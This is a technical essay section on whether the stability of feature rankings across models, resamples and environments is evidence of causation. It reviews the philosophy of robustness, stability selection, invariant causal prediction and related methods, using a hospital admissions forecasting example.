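Philosophers have argued about this kind of agreement for decades. In 1966 the population biologist Richard Levins defended comparing several simplified models of the same thing. Each model is wrong somewhere, but a result that holds in all of them probably doesn't depend on any one simplification. As he put it, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Wimsatt's *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981) extended the idea to any set of different ways to detect or measure something. It opens with Charles Peirce's comparison of good reasoning to a cable of many slender fibres rather than a chain, which depends on every link.

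Wimsatt also knew that agreement between models can be misleading. Results from many mathematical models had suggested that natural selection between groups of animals is rarely important. The biologist Michael Wade then found that the models shared simplifying assumptions that made group selection look weak.

The best-known objection to treating agreement among models as evidence comes from Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*. If one of the models is true, anything they all imply is true, but this follows from the true model alone. If all the models are false, it is unclear why their agreement should be evidence of anything except a shared assumption. Orzack and Sober concluded that robustness "lacks proper definition" (quoted in Bycroft 2010, *Going Outside the Model*).

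Their objection applies well to retrained forecasters. Every network at the hospital learns from records without smoke, so an analyst who interprets the rankings causally makes the same false assumption each time. But the objection is too strong as a general rule. When models are false in different ways and would be unlikely to agree on a result unless it were true, their agreement is evidence for it by Bayes' rule.

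In a 2018 reply, Jonah Schupbach explains more usefully what "different" should mean. A new method adds support if it would probably have given a conflicting result if a rival explanation of the earlier agreement were correct. When the botanist Robert Brown saw particles from pollen grains jiggling in water, one explanation was that they were alive. Looking at more species of pollen would have done little to test this. Brown ruled out that explanation when he saw the same motion in powdered glass and rock.

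An analyst can apply the same test when inhaler sales consistently rank first. Retraining from new seeds tests whether the rank is due to training luck, and switching to a convolutional network tests whether it is due to the transformer's bias towards recent time steps. But both checks will give the same result whether smoke explains the rank or sales cause admissions, so they don't change the odds between those two explanations.

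In a related debate about witnesses, the philosopher C. I. Lewis observed that several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story can be convincing together. Erik Olsson's *Against Coherence* (2005) stresses that the witnesses must be independent and that each report must be some evidence by itself. A report that is no evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1, and multiplying such ratios gives 1 however many witnesses agree.

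Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed that two matching reports from one source can be stronger evidence than one from each of two sources. In their model, a reliable instrument reports the truth, and an unreliable one gives a positive report with probability $a$, whatever the truth is. If each instrument has a 10% chance of being reliable and $a = 0.2$, two positive reports from one instrument have a likelihood ratio of 3.8, compared with 2.4 for one positive report from each of two instruments. An unreliable instrument would seldom give two positive reports in a row, so the repetition suggests that the instrument is reliable. If $a$ is instead 0.8, reports from two instruments are slightly stronger evidence, with a ratio of 1.3 compared with 1.2.

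This is close to the best case for trusting a stable ranking from a single procedure, but it assumes that an unreliable source picks a new random answer every time. If the source repeats its first answer instead, the ratio for $a = 0.2$ stays at 1.6 after any number of reports. Training luck resembles the random source, while a latent confounder resembles the one that repeats itself.

### Resampling the data and rerunning the algorithm

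Causal-discovery researchers have long used stability to measure confidence in an edge, and they have partly tested this measure. The usual method is the bootstrap. An analyst samples rows from the dataset with replacement until the sample is as large as the dataset, runs the discovery algorithm on the sample, and repeats this a hundred times or more. An edge's confidence score is the share of the resulting graphs that contain it.

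In *Data Analysis with Bayesian Networks* (2013, first published in 1999), Friedman, Goldszmidt and Wyner distinguish two meanings of such a score. It might measure how likely the edge is to be real, or only how strongly a particular technique supports it. They tested the first meaning on datasets of 100 to 1,000 rows from three known networks with 37 to 100 variables. Edges with high scores were rarely false, even in small datasets, and most errors were missed edges.

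The score an edge needed to be trustworthy differed between networks. On a medical monitoring network, a threshold of 0.8 gave few false edges and a reasonable number of true ones. On a network of words from newsgroup messages, few edges reached 0.8, and a threshold of 0.65 was enough to keep out most false ones. The researchers couldn't explain the difference. Someone with a new dataset and no known graph would not know which threshold to use.

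Kummerfeld and Rix (2019), in *Simulations evaluating resampling methods for causal discovery*, checked the calibration of such scores for one algorithm, greedy equivalence search. They compared the bootstrap with subsampling (drawing 90% of the rows without replacement). Both did well on 500 random linear models at each sample size. Bootstrap scores were typically within 10 percentage points of the observed frequencies, and subsampling scores within 5.

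They then used two expert-built models, one of liver disorders and one of the effects of oxygen shortage at birth. Subsampling was poorly calibrated on both. The bootstrap was well calibrated on the liver model but poorly calibrated on the birth model. Scores were more often too high than too low. On the birth model, calibration got worse as the data grew from 100 to about 500 rows, then improved.

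Banerjee, Andrews and Kummerfeld (2025), in *An extensive simulation study evaluating the interaction of resampling techniques*, extended these tests to two algorithms, several kinds of random graph, and datasets of 40 to 10,240 rows. On sparse graphs with 100 variables, the average gap between score and observed frequency stayed below 0.02 with 90% subsampling, but with the plain bootstrap it could remain at 0.07 to 0.08 even with 10,240 rows.

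The bootstrap's trouble is another case of counting one witness twice. If row $i$ appears $w_i$ times in a resampled dataset, the effective number of rows is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx \frac{n}{2}.$$

An algorithm that treats all $n$ rows as separate observations therefore overestimates its evidence by a factor of about two and accepts too many edges. When Banerjee and colleagues gave it the effective number of observations instead, the gap fell below 0.05 at every sample size.

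Good calibration is also weak evidence that a method can identify edges when few pairs are connected. A graph with 100 variables has 4,950 pairs, and in the sparse graphs only about 100 of them, or 2%, are connected. A method that gave every pair a score of 0.02 would be almost perfectly calibrated without identifying any edges.

Ordinary resampling would scramble the order of a time series. Debeire, Gerhardus and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrap aggregation and confidence measures to improve time series causal discovery*, avoid this by resampling whole windows, so each value keeps its past. They ran PCMCI+ on every resampled dataset and took a majority vote on each edge. The vote gave fewer false edges and better overall accuracy than a single run, especially with short series, many variables or strong dependence on past values. So using the results that recur across resampled data can improve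 a graph when random error is the main problem.

To test the confidence scores, they generated 5,000 new datasets for each of 500 simulated systems and recorded how often PCMCI+ found each edge. The scores from one dataset differed from these frequencies by an average of slightly under 3 percentage points for lagged edges and 7 points for edges within a time step. The scores therefore accurately predicted how often PCMCI+ would find an edge in new data, but the test didn't measure whether the edges were real. If PCMCI+ wrongly found an edge in every dataset, a score of 100% for that edge would count as perfect.

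PCMCI+ assumes no latent confounders, and the calibration tests by Kummerfeld, Rix, Banerjee and Andrews also used systems where the algorithm had data on every variable. They are good evidence about the top row of the table of repeated datasets but provide little evidence about the other two rows.

### A guarantee on the number of false selections

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, proved a limit on how many mistakes can survive a stability check. Their method runs a selection procedure such as Lasso on many random halves of the data and keeps the inputs that it selects in at least a share $\pi$ of them. With $p$ candidate inputs, of which the procedure selects $q$ on average, the expected number of false selections $V$ satisfies

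$$E(V) \le \frac{1}{2\pi - 1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{p}.$$

For 1,000 inputs, $q = 28$ and $\pi = 0.9$, this gives 784 / 800, or slightly less than one false selection.

The reasoning is simple when the halves come in pairs that split the data:

1. Suppose the procedure is equally likely to select any of the irrelevant inputs and is no worse than random guessing. It then selects a given irrelevant input from one half with probability at most $q/p$.
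2. The two halves of a split are independent, so it selects that input from both with probability at most $(q/p)^2$.
3. An input selected in 90% of halves is missing from 10% of them. Those can spoil at most 20% of the splits, so both halves select it in at least 80% of splits. In general, the share is at least $2\pi - 1$.
4. A quantity that is never negative and averages $m$ can reach $c$ with probability at most $m/c$. The input therefore passes with probability at most $(q/p)^2/(2\pi-1)$, and adding this up over at most $p$ irrelevant inputs gives the bound.

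The equal-chance assumption in step 1 is strong, as Meinshausen and Bühlmann acknowledge, because some irrelevant inputs usually resemble relevant ones more than others do. The proof also assumes that the rows are independent, and daily hospital records are not independent.

To test the method, they took data on 4,088 genes in 115 samples of a bacterium that makes vitamin B2. They shuffled all but six genes across the samples, which destroyed any relation between the shuffled genes and vitamin production. A Lasso tuned for prediction selected 14 of the shuffled genes. With stability selection and some extra randomness in the penalty, all six intact genes ranked above every shuffled one.

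The bound counts a selected input as false only if its coefficient in the statistical model is zero, whether or not it causes the outcome. Inhaler sales have a coefficient of 1.2 in the best forecast of admissions, so selecting them would not count as an error. The same holds for the six intact genes, which the researchers chose from the 200 most strongly associated with vitamin production, though nobody showed that they cause it.

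In *Variable selection with error control*, Shah and Samworth (2011) removed the equal-chance assumption by changing what the bound covers. Their bound limits how many inputs pass stability selection even though the underlying procedure rarely selects them from half the data. They argue that one can't hope for more, because stability selection can only reflect the procedure it repeats. Lasso would select inhaler sales from nearly every half of a long hospital record, so the bound doesn't cover sales.

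If stability reflects the underlying procedure, it should help more when that procedure estimates a causal quantity. Stekhoven, Moraes and colleagues (2012) used such a procedure in *Causal stability ranking*. On each half of the data, their method infers which causal graphs fit and computes a lower limit on every gene's total effect. It then ranks genes by how often they come near the top. They applied it to 47 expression profiles of the plant *Arabidopsis*, covering 21,326 genes, to find genes that affect flowering time.

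Five of the top 25 genes were already known to regulate flowering. The team grew plants with other top genes knocked out and could test nine of them. Four of the nine differed significantly from normal plants in at least one of three measurements. The team did not correct for multiple tests, but chance would produce only about one such result among nine. They did not knock out randomly chosen genes for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show how much more often top-ranked genes have such effects than average genes.

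A second test used yeast, for which 234 experiments had measured the effects of actual interventions. The stability ranking found more of the largest effects than the same causal estimates without the stability step, and more than Lasso or plain correlation. This is good evidence that stability can improve a causal ranking, though the estimates still assume no hidden variables.

### Orderings on which all good models agree

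An analyst can also use disagreement between models to decide which pairs of inputs to leave unranked. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) take all models whose error is below some limit and rank one input above another only if every one of these models does. The result is a partial order, in which some pairs have no ranking.

Their motivating example uses five neural networks with similar accuracy. The true function treats inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ symmetrically, and they have the same value in the case explained, so neither should rank higher. Four networks ranked $x_2$ first. Averaging the scores also put $x_2$ first, at 4.65 against 3.90, and so did averaging the ranks, with a consensus measure of 0.87 out of 1. But the one network that didn't rank $x_2$ first was the second most accurate of the five. The partial order keeps only the claims that $x_1$ and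 $x_2$ both matter more than $x_3$.

A higher error limit admits more models and leaves fewer claims that hold for all of them, so the team looks for a limit at which a small increase would not remove many claims. Their method makes fewer claims than averaging the scores or ranks over models within the limit, but they prove that it never contradicts that average.

The method correctly leaves the hospital's two similar pollen stations unranked. Swapping the eastern and western weights raises the model's error by only 0.0016, so almost any sensible error limit allows either station to rank first.

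Inhaler sales are another matter. Suppose the hospital ranks inputs by the average size of input times gradient, which is proportional to 2.68 for sales and 1.00 for pollen. The cheapest way for a linear forecaster to make them equal is to move both to 1.84, which raises the mean squared error by

$$\frac{(2.68-1.00)^2}{2} \approx 1.4.$$

The best possible error is 2.8, so every linear forecaster whose error is within 50% of that ranks sales above pollen. The partial order would include this ranking because it holds for all of those forecasters.

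### How to calibrate rank spread

The resampling studies provide a template, since they compare scores with known graphs, but a study of rank spread would need some changes.

Researchers would first simulate several hundred systems that differ in the number of series, the number of parents, noise and the amount of data. Some should satisfy the assumptions of Wang and colleagues' theorem. Others should break one assumption at a time, with a persistent latent variable, slow sampling or a poorly measured cause. For each system, the researchers would generate several datasets and train several networks on each. They would then record every candidate's mean rank and average raw score, and the spread of its rank separately across inputs, seeds and datasets. Random ranks among $n$ candidates have a spread of $\sqrt{(n^2-1)/12}$, so dividing each observed spread by this figure would make systems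 of different sizes easier to compare.

Next, they would fit two formulas for the probability of a true edge, one using only the mean rank and raw score and the other adding the spread. They would test both on systems not used in the fitting. They would split the data by system because candidates for the same target compete for the same ranks. If adding the spread does not improve the probabilities for the new systems, the likelihood ratio of a low spread is close to 1 given the mean rank and raw score.

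To check a claim of 90% confidence to within 3 percentage points, the study needs about 400 independent edges with that score. Edges from the same system are not independent. If each system contributes ten edges whose errors have a correlation of 0.1, the study needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many, or about 760 edges from 76 systems. It would need that many for each kind of violated assumption, because a pooled figure could hide the failures that matter most.

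Suppose 90% of stable, high-ranking edges are real in simulated systems without latent confounders, and 40% are real in systems with them. If half of the simulated systems have confounders and both kinds produce the same number of such edges, 65% of these edges are real overall. That would be the right probability for the hospital only if confounded datasets were as common among real hospital records as in the simulation, and the analyst can't determine this from the rank spread.

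## Stability under changed conditions and interventions

Retraining and resampling recompute a ranking while the process that generates the data stays the same, whereas a relation is invariant if it stays the same when part of that process changes. Suppose the pharmacies near the hospital start running unrecorded promotions at random, which raises the variance of the noise in inhaler sales from 1 to 11. The best forecast's weight on sales is 6 divided by the variance of sales, so it falls from 6/5 = 1.2 to 6/15 = 0.4. The weights on pollen and temperature remain 1.0 and 0.5, so sales drop from first place to last in a gradient ranking.

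The analyst has to refit the model to see this. A network trained before the promotions would keep its weight of 1.2, and its ranking would look just as stable. But its mean squared error would rise from 2.8 to 17.2, which is worse than the error of 10 from ignoring sales altogether. Even after refitting, input times gradient would still rank sales first because promotions also make sales vary more, so the changed weight is a better clue than the rank.

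### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a statistical procedure. If nothing intervenes on the target itself, its distribution given all its parents is the same in every environment. The procedure looks for sets of inputs with that property:

1. For every possible set of inputs, including the empty set, test the hypothesis that one regression on those inputs holds in all environments, with the same weights and the same distribution of errors.
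2. Keep every set that the test does not reject.
3. Report only the inputs that appear in all the surviving sets.

If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most $\alpha$, the reported set $\hat S$ satisfies

$$P(\hat S \subseteq \text{parents}) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

If the test doesn't reject the set of true parents, the intersection of the accepted sets can contain only true parents, however many other sets are tested. The analyst therefore doesn't need to correct for multiple testing.

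The earlier chain, in which X causes Y and Y causes Z, illustrates this. In environment 1, X has variance 1 and the noise in Z has variance 0.25. In environment 2, both variances are 4. The equation Y := X + noise, with noise of variance 1, holds in both environments.

| Inputs used to predict Y | Weights in environment 1 | Error variance | Weights in environment 2 | Error variance | Survives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
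| None | – | 2.00 | – | 5.00 | No |
| X | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Z | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 2.22 | No |
| X and Z | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.80 | No |

The procedure rejects every set except the one containing only X, so it returns X. It rejects the most accurate model in each environment because that model uses an effect of Y as a predictor.

The weight on the cause stays the same only when the regression includes nothing but causes. With Z included, the weight on X rises from 0.2 to 0.8, so an analyst who saw only the full model would see both weights change and might distrust both inputs.

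The result also depends on what differs between the environments. If only the variance of X differs, the full model has weights of 0.2 and 0.8 in both environments, so its ranking is stable but wrong. The procedure still correctly selects X, because X is the only variable in both surviving sets, {X} and {X, Z}. If only the noise in Z differs, Y has variance 2 in both environments, so the empty set also survives. The intersection is then empty, and the procedure returns no variables.

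Peters and colleagues prove that, in linear models with normally distributed noise, intervening separately on every variable except the target is enough to reveal all of the target's parents, provided each intervention shifts the variable's mean or noise. A single intervention can also be enough, for example when it changes a parent that all the other parents point to. Intervening on an effect of the target only rules out that effect as a parent.

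The simulations covered 100 settings, with 1,000 datasets for each. The procedure kept its rate of false discoveries within the guaranteed 5% limit, while every other method had a rate of 40% or more in some settings. But because the procedure was cautious, it recovered the exact set of parents more often than its competitors in only 23 settings, compared with 54 for LiNGAM, a method that relies on non-Gaussian noise.

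### Environments that change too little or too much

With a single environment, or several identical ones, the empty set always passes the invariance test, so the procedure identifies no causes. An analyst can sometimes create environments by splitting the records on something that isn't an effect of the target, such as the calendar year. The guarantee still holds if the dataset contains all the parents, although Peters and colleagues leave open how many parents such a split would reveal. At the hospital, splitting by season could give wrong results because wildfire smoke is seasonal and unmeasured.

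A change to the target's own equation causes a different failure. If the hospital starts admitting milder cases, the relation between pollen and admissions changes, and the test rejects the true parents. Often it rejects every other set too, so the analyst again has nothing to report. If the analyst knows the maximum number of environments that such changes affect, they can instead test whether a set is invariant after leaving out up to that many environments.

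Latent confounders are harmless in some environments and dangerous in others. The unrecorded promotions change only sales. Pollen and temperature then form an invariant set, with an error variance of 10 before and after, and every set that contains sales fails. (The empty set survives too, so the procedure names no parents until pollen and temperature also change.)

If a bad fire season raises the variance of smoke from 1 to 4, the error variance of the forecast without sales rises from 10 to 37, so the test rejects the true measured parents. With sales, the weight on sales moves only from 1.2 to 1.41 and the error variance from 2.8 to 3.1. The test would detect these changes in a large dataset but might miss them in a small one, and the procedure would then count sales as a cause. If sales tracked smoke exactly, even unlimited data would not help, because the weight on sales would be 1.5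 and the error variance 1 in both seasons. Every set that passed the test would contain sales.

Peters and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that no environment changes a hidden confounder. They also sketch a version for confounders that affect the parents, like the dry wind that raised both pollen and admissions. It requires only that the unexplained part of the target has the same distribution in every environment, even if it is related to the inputs. Ordinary regression can't find the right weights when they are related, and the work in a brute-force search grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

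### Reweighting the data instead of changing the world

New environments are often unavailable, so Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Graph Learning via Distributional Invariance of Cause-Effect Relationship*, make artificial ones from a single dataset. Their method, GLIDE, starts from source variables, which have no parents. It discards rows selectively to create $m$ smaller datasets in which the sources have different distributions. For a variable $X$ and a candidate set of parents $Z$, it then computes

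$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl\|P_i(X\mid Z)-\bar P(X\mid Z)\bigr\|^2,$$

where $P_i$ is the estimate from dataset $i$ and $\bar P$ is the average of these estimates. The candidate set with the smallest variance becomes the parents of $X$.

GLIDE's variance is calculated for a set of inputs together, by re-estimating a whole conditional distribution in each dataset, whereas rank spread concerns one input in one trained network. Traffic near the tunnel had the largest possible rank spread, but given traffic, closures and the other inputs, the distribution of admissions is the same however often the tunnel closes. GLIDE's variance would therefore be zero, so GLIDE would not penalise a cause for having a switch.

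Nguyen and colleagues prove that the variance is zero exactly when $X$ is independent of all the sources outside $Z$, given $Z$. Because this is a conditional independence in the original data, the artificial datasets contain no new evidence about what would happen if the world changed.

The direction of the arrows has to come from the assumptions, above all the assumption that the sources are known. The data don't identify the sources, so GLIDE substitutes a set of mutually independent variables, starting with those that depend on the fewest others. In the chain from X through Y to Z, all three variables depend on each other, so any of them could be chosen. If GLIDE picks X, reweighting leaves $P(Y\mid X)$ unchanged, and X correctly becomes the parent of Y. If it picks Z, reweighting leaves $P(Y\mid Z)$ unchanged, and Z wrongly becomes the parent of Y. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that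 observational data don't generally give a unique answer, but they found that the choice of set made little difference to accuracy in their experiments.

Their uniqueness theorem also places two restrictions on the other parents of a variable's effects. Over 75% of variables in the real-world graphs they examined met both. The method also assumes that no common causes are missing, and that assumption fails at the hospital. Sales, pollen and temperature are mutually independent, so GLIDE would treat all three as sources. Keeping more of the high-sales days doesn't change the distribution of admissions given all three inputs, so GLIDE would accept sales as a parent of admissions. The unrecorded promotions revealed that sales don't cause admissions because they weakened the link between sales and smoke. Discarding days can't do that, since each remaining day still has the smoke that produced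 its sales.

The method does well when its assumptions are reasonable. On a standard dataset of 11 signalling molecules in human immune cells, with 17 accepted links, it reported no false links, whereas 22% of the next-best method's links were false. Its graph still differed from the accepted one by 8.7 links on average, so it presumably missed about half of the accepted links.

### What robust agents must have learned

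*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) shows that a system that copes with changed conditions must have a causal model, under a demanding definition of coping. The definition uses regret, which is how much worse an agent's decisions do on average than those of the best possible decision rule. If the agent has zero regret under a large enough set of interventions, an observer can reconstruct the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that affects the agent's payoff. If the regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction has errors that grow in proportion to the regret, and the graph may be missing some weak arrows.

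The proof recovers probabilities from the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent has to bet on whether tomorrow will be busy at the hospital, and forcing pollen high makes a busy day 80% likely. Tell the agent that someone will force a quiet day with probability $q$ and otherwise force pollen high. The chance of a busy day is $0.8(1-q)$, so a perfect agent stops betting on one when

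$$0.8\,(1-q) = 0.5, \qquad \text{that is, at } q = 0.375.$$

An observer who sees the agent switch at 0.375 can infer the 80%. If the agent switches at a different point when pollen is forced low, pollen affects admissions. Intervening on inhaler sales would leave the switching point unchanged. The observer can recover the rest of the graph by asking similar questions about variables further upstream.

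The assumptions are strong:

- The agent must do well under interventions on every relevant variable, including those it can't observe, such as smoke.
- Someone tells the agent which intervention has occurred.
- The agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its payoff.
- The best decision depends on how those variables are distributed.

The result also fails for a few finely tuned environments. None of this justifies inferring causes from a ranking that is stable in one environment. The hospital's forecaster would keep adding 1.2 to its forecast for every unit of sales even after someone intervened to set sales, so it lacks the robustness the theorem requires.

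Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the result to agents whose actions affect their environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that pursue new goals in an unchanged environment. An observer can infer from a sufficiently capable agent's choices how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. But these probabilities don't generally determine which variables cause which within the same time step, so adapting to new environments requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals does.

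That limit remains in Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), which judges performance on average rather than in the worst case and allows random choices. With incomplete observations, Nayebi proves only that the agent needs some memory that predicts what it will observe. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) also covers random choices and incomplete observations, and finds that random agents yield less accurate world models than deterministic ones.

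A post on the forum LessWrong, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects that the theorem concerns behaviour. An observer can reconstruct a graph from the agent's choices, but the agent need not contain or use anything like it, and the graph depends on which variables the observer asks about. The post also calls it unnatural to tell the agent about each intervention. One of the paper's authors replied that adapting without being told is harder, so the theorem also covers any agent that manages it. This is a good answer about what robust agents must know, but it doesn't establish whether any real system is robust enough for the theorem to apply.

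### Running time backwards

For time series, reversing the data is an easy check. If one series drives another, the arrow between them should flip when the data run backwards. In *Interpretable Models for Granger Causality Using Self-explaining Neural Networks*, Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2021) trained one network on the original series and another on the reversed series. They then chose the cutoff for drawing arrows that made the original graph agree best with the reversed-data graph after flipping its arrows. They had to exclude graphs with no arrows or every possible arrow, because such graphs are very stable regardless of the true causal structure.

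On Lorenz-96 with 20 variables, Marcinkevičs and Vogt's procedure had a balanced accuracy of 0.98 in an easier version and 0.89 in a harder one. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of real links found and the share of absent links correctly left out. On simulated brain scans it was 0.65, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Marcinkevičs and Vogt call the procedure a heuristic because the existing proof that time reversal works covers only linear models.

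Reversing the time order of the data can expose one kind of hidden common cause. Suppose two monitors record the same slowly changing smoke level at the same time, one more precisely than the other. Past readings from the precise monitor help to forecast the other's readings, which creates a false causal arrow from the precise monitor to the other. In a linear model with normal noise, the data look the same in both directions of time, so the arrow doesn't flip as it would for a real cause. But the check would miss a false arrow from inhaler sales to admissions. Smoke raises sales today and admissions tomorrow, so in reversed time admissions come first and help to forecast sales, and the arrow flips.

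### Intervening on the real system

Changing inhaler sales at random is the most direct way to find out whether they cause admissions. Suppose the pharmacies flip a coin each day to decide whether to run a promotion that raises sales by 2 units. If the forecaster's weight of 1.2 were the causal effect, the promotion would raise the next day's admissions by 2.4 on average. Admissions have a standard deviation of about 3.35, so if the days are independent, 41 promotion days and 41 ordinary days would give a 90% chance of detecting such a rise with a standard test at the 5% level.

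The coin flip rules out smoke and every other common cause, because none of them can influence the coin. It also rules out the possibility that sales respond to admissions, or that someone misdated the records. It doesn't show that an effect is direct. If promotions did raise admissions, sales might act through another variable, and the promotion might affect people in other ways, such as by drawing them into crowded shops.

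Often nobody can run such an experiment, and *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016) points out how hard it is to validate causal discovery from the data at hand. A benchmark with a known causal graph lets researchers test the procedure on other data. This can rule out the possibility that the procedure produces stable rankings regardless of the graph, as it might if it always favoured recent time steps. But it can't rule out a latent confounder in the hospital's own records.

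Results from real interventions can also serve as the answers for a benchmark. Peters and colleagues used measurements of 6,170 yeast genes, including data from 1,479 experiments that each deleted a single gene. To test whether one gene affects another, they left the deletion of the suspected cause out of the training data, then checked whether that deletion had pushed the other gene's activity into the top or bottom 1% of its normal range. About 9.2% of gene pairs pass this check, so even a stable ranking of suspected causes beats chance only if more than 9.2% of its top pairs pass.
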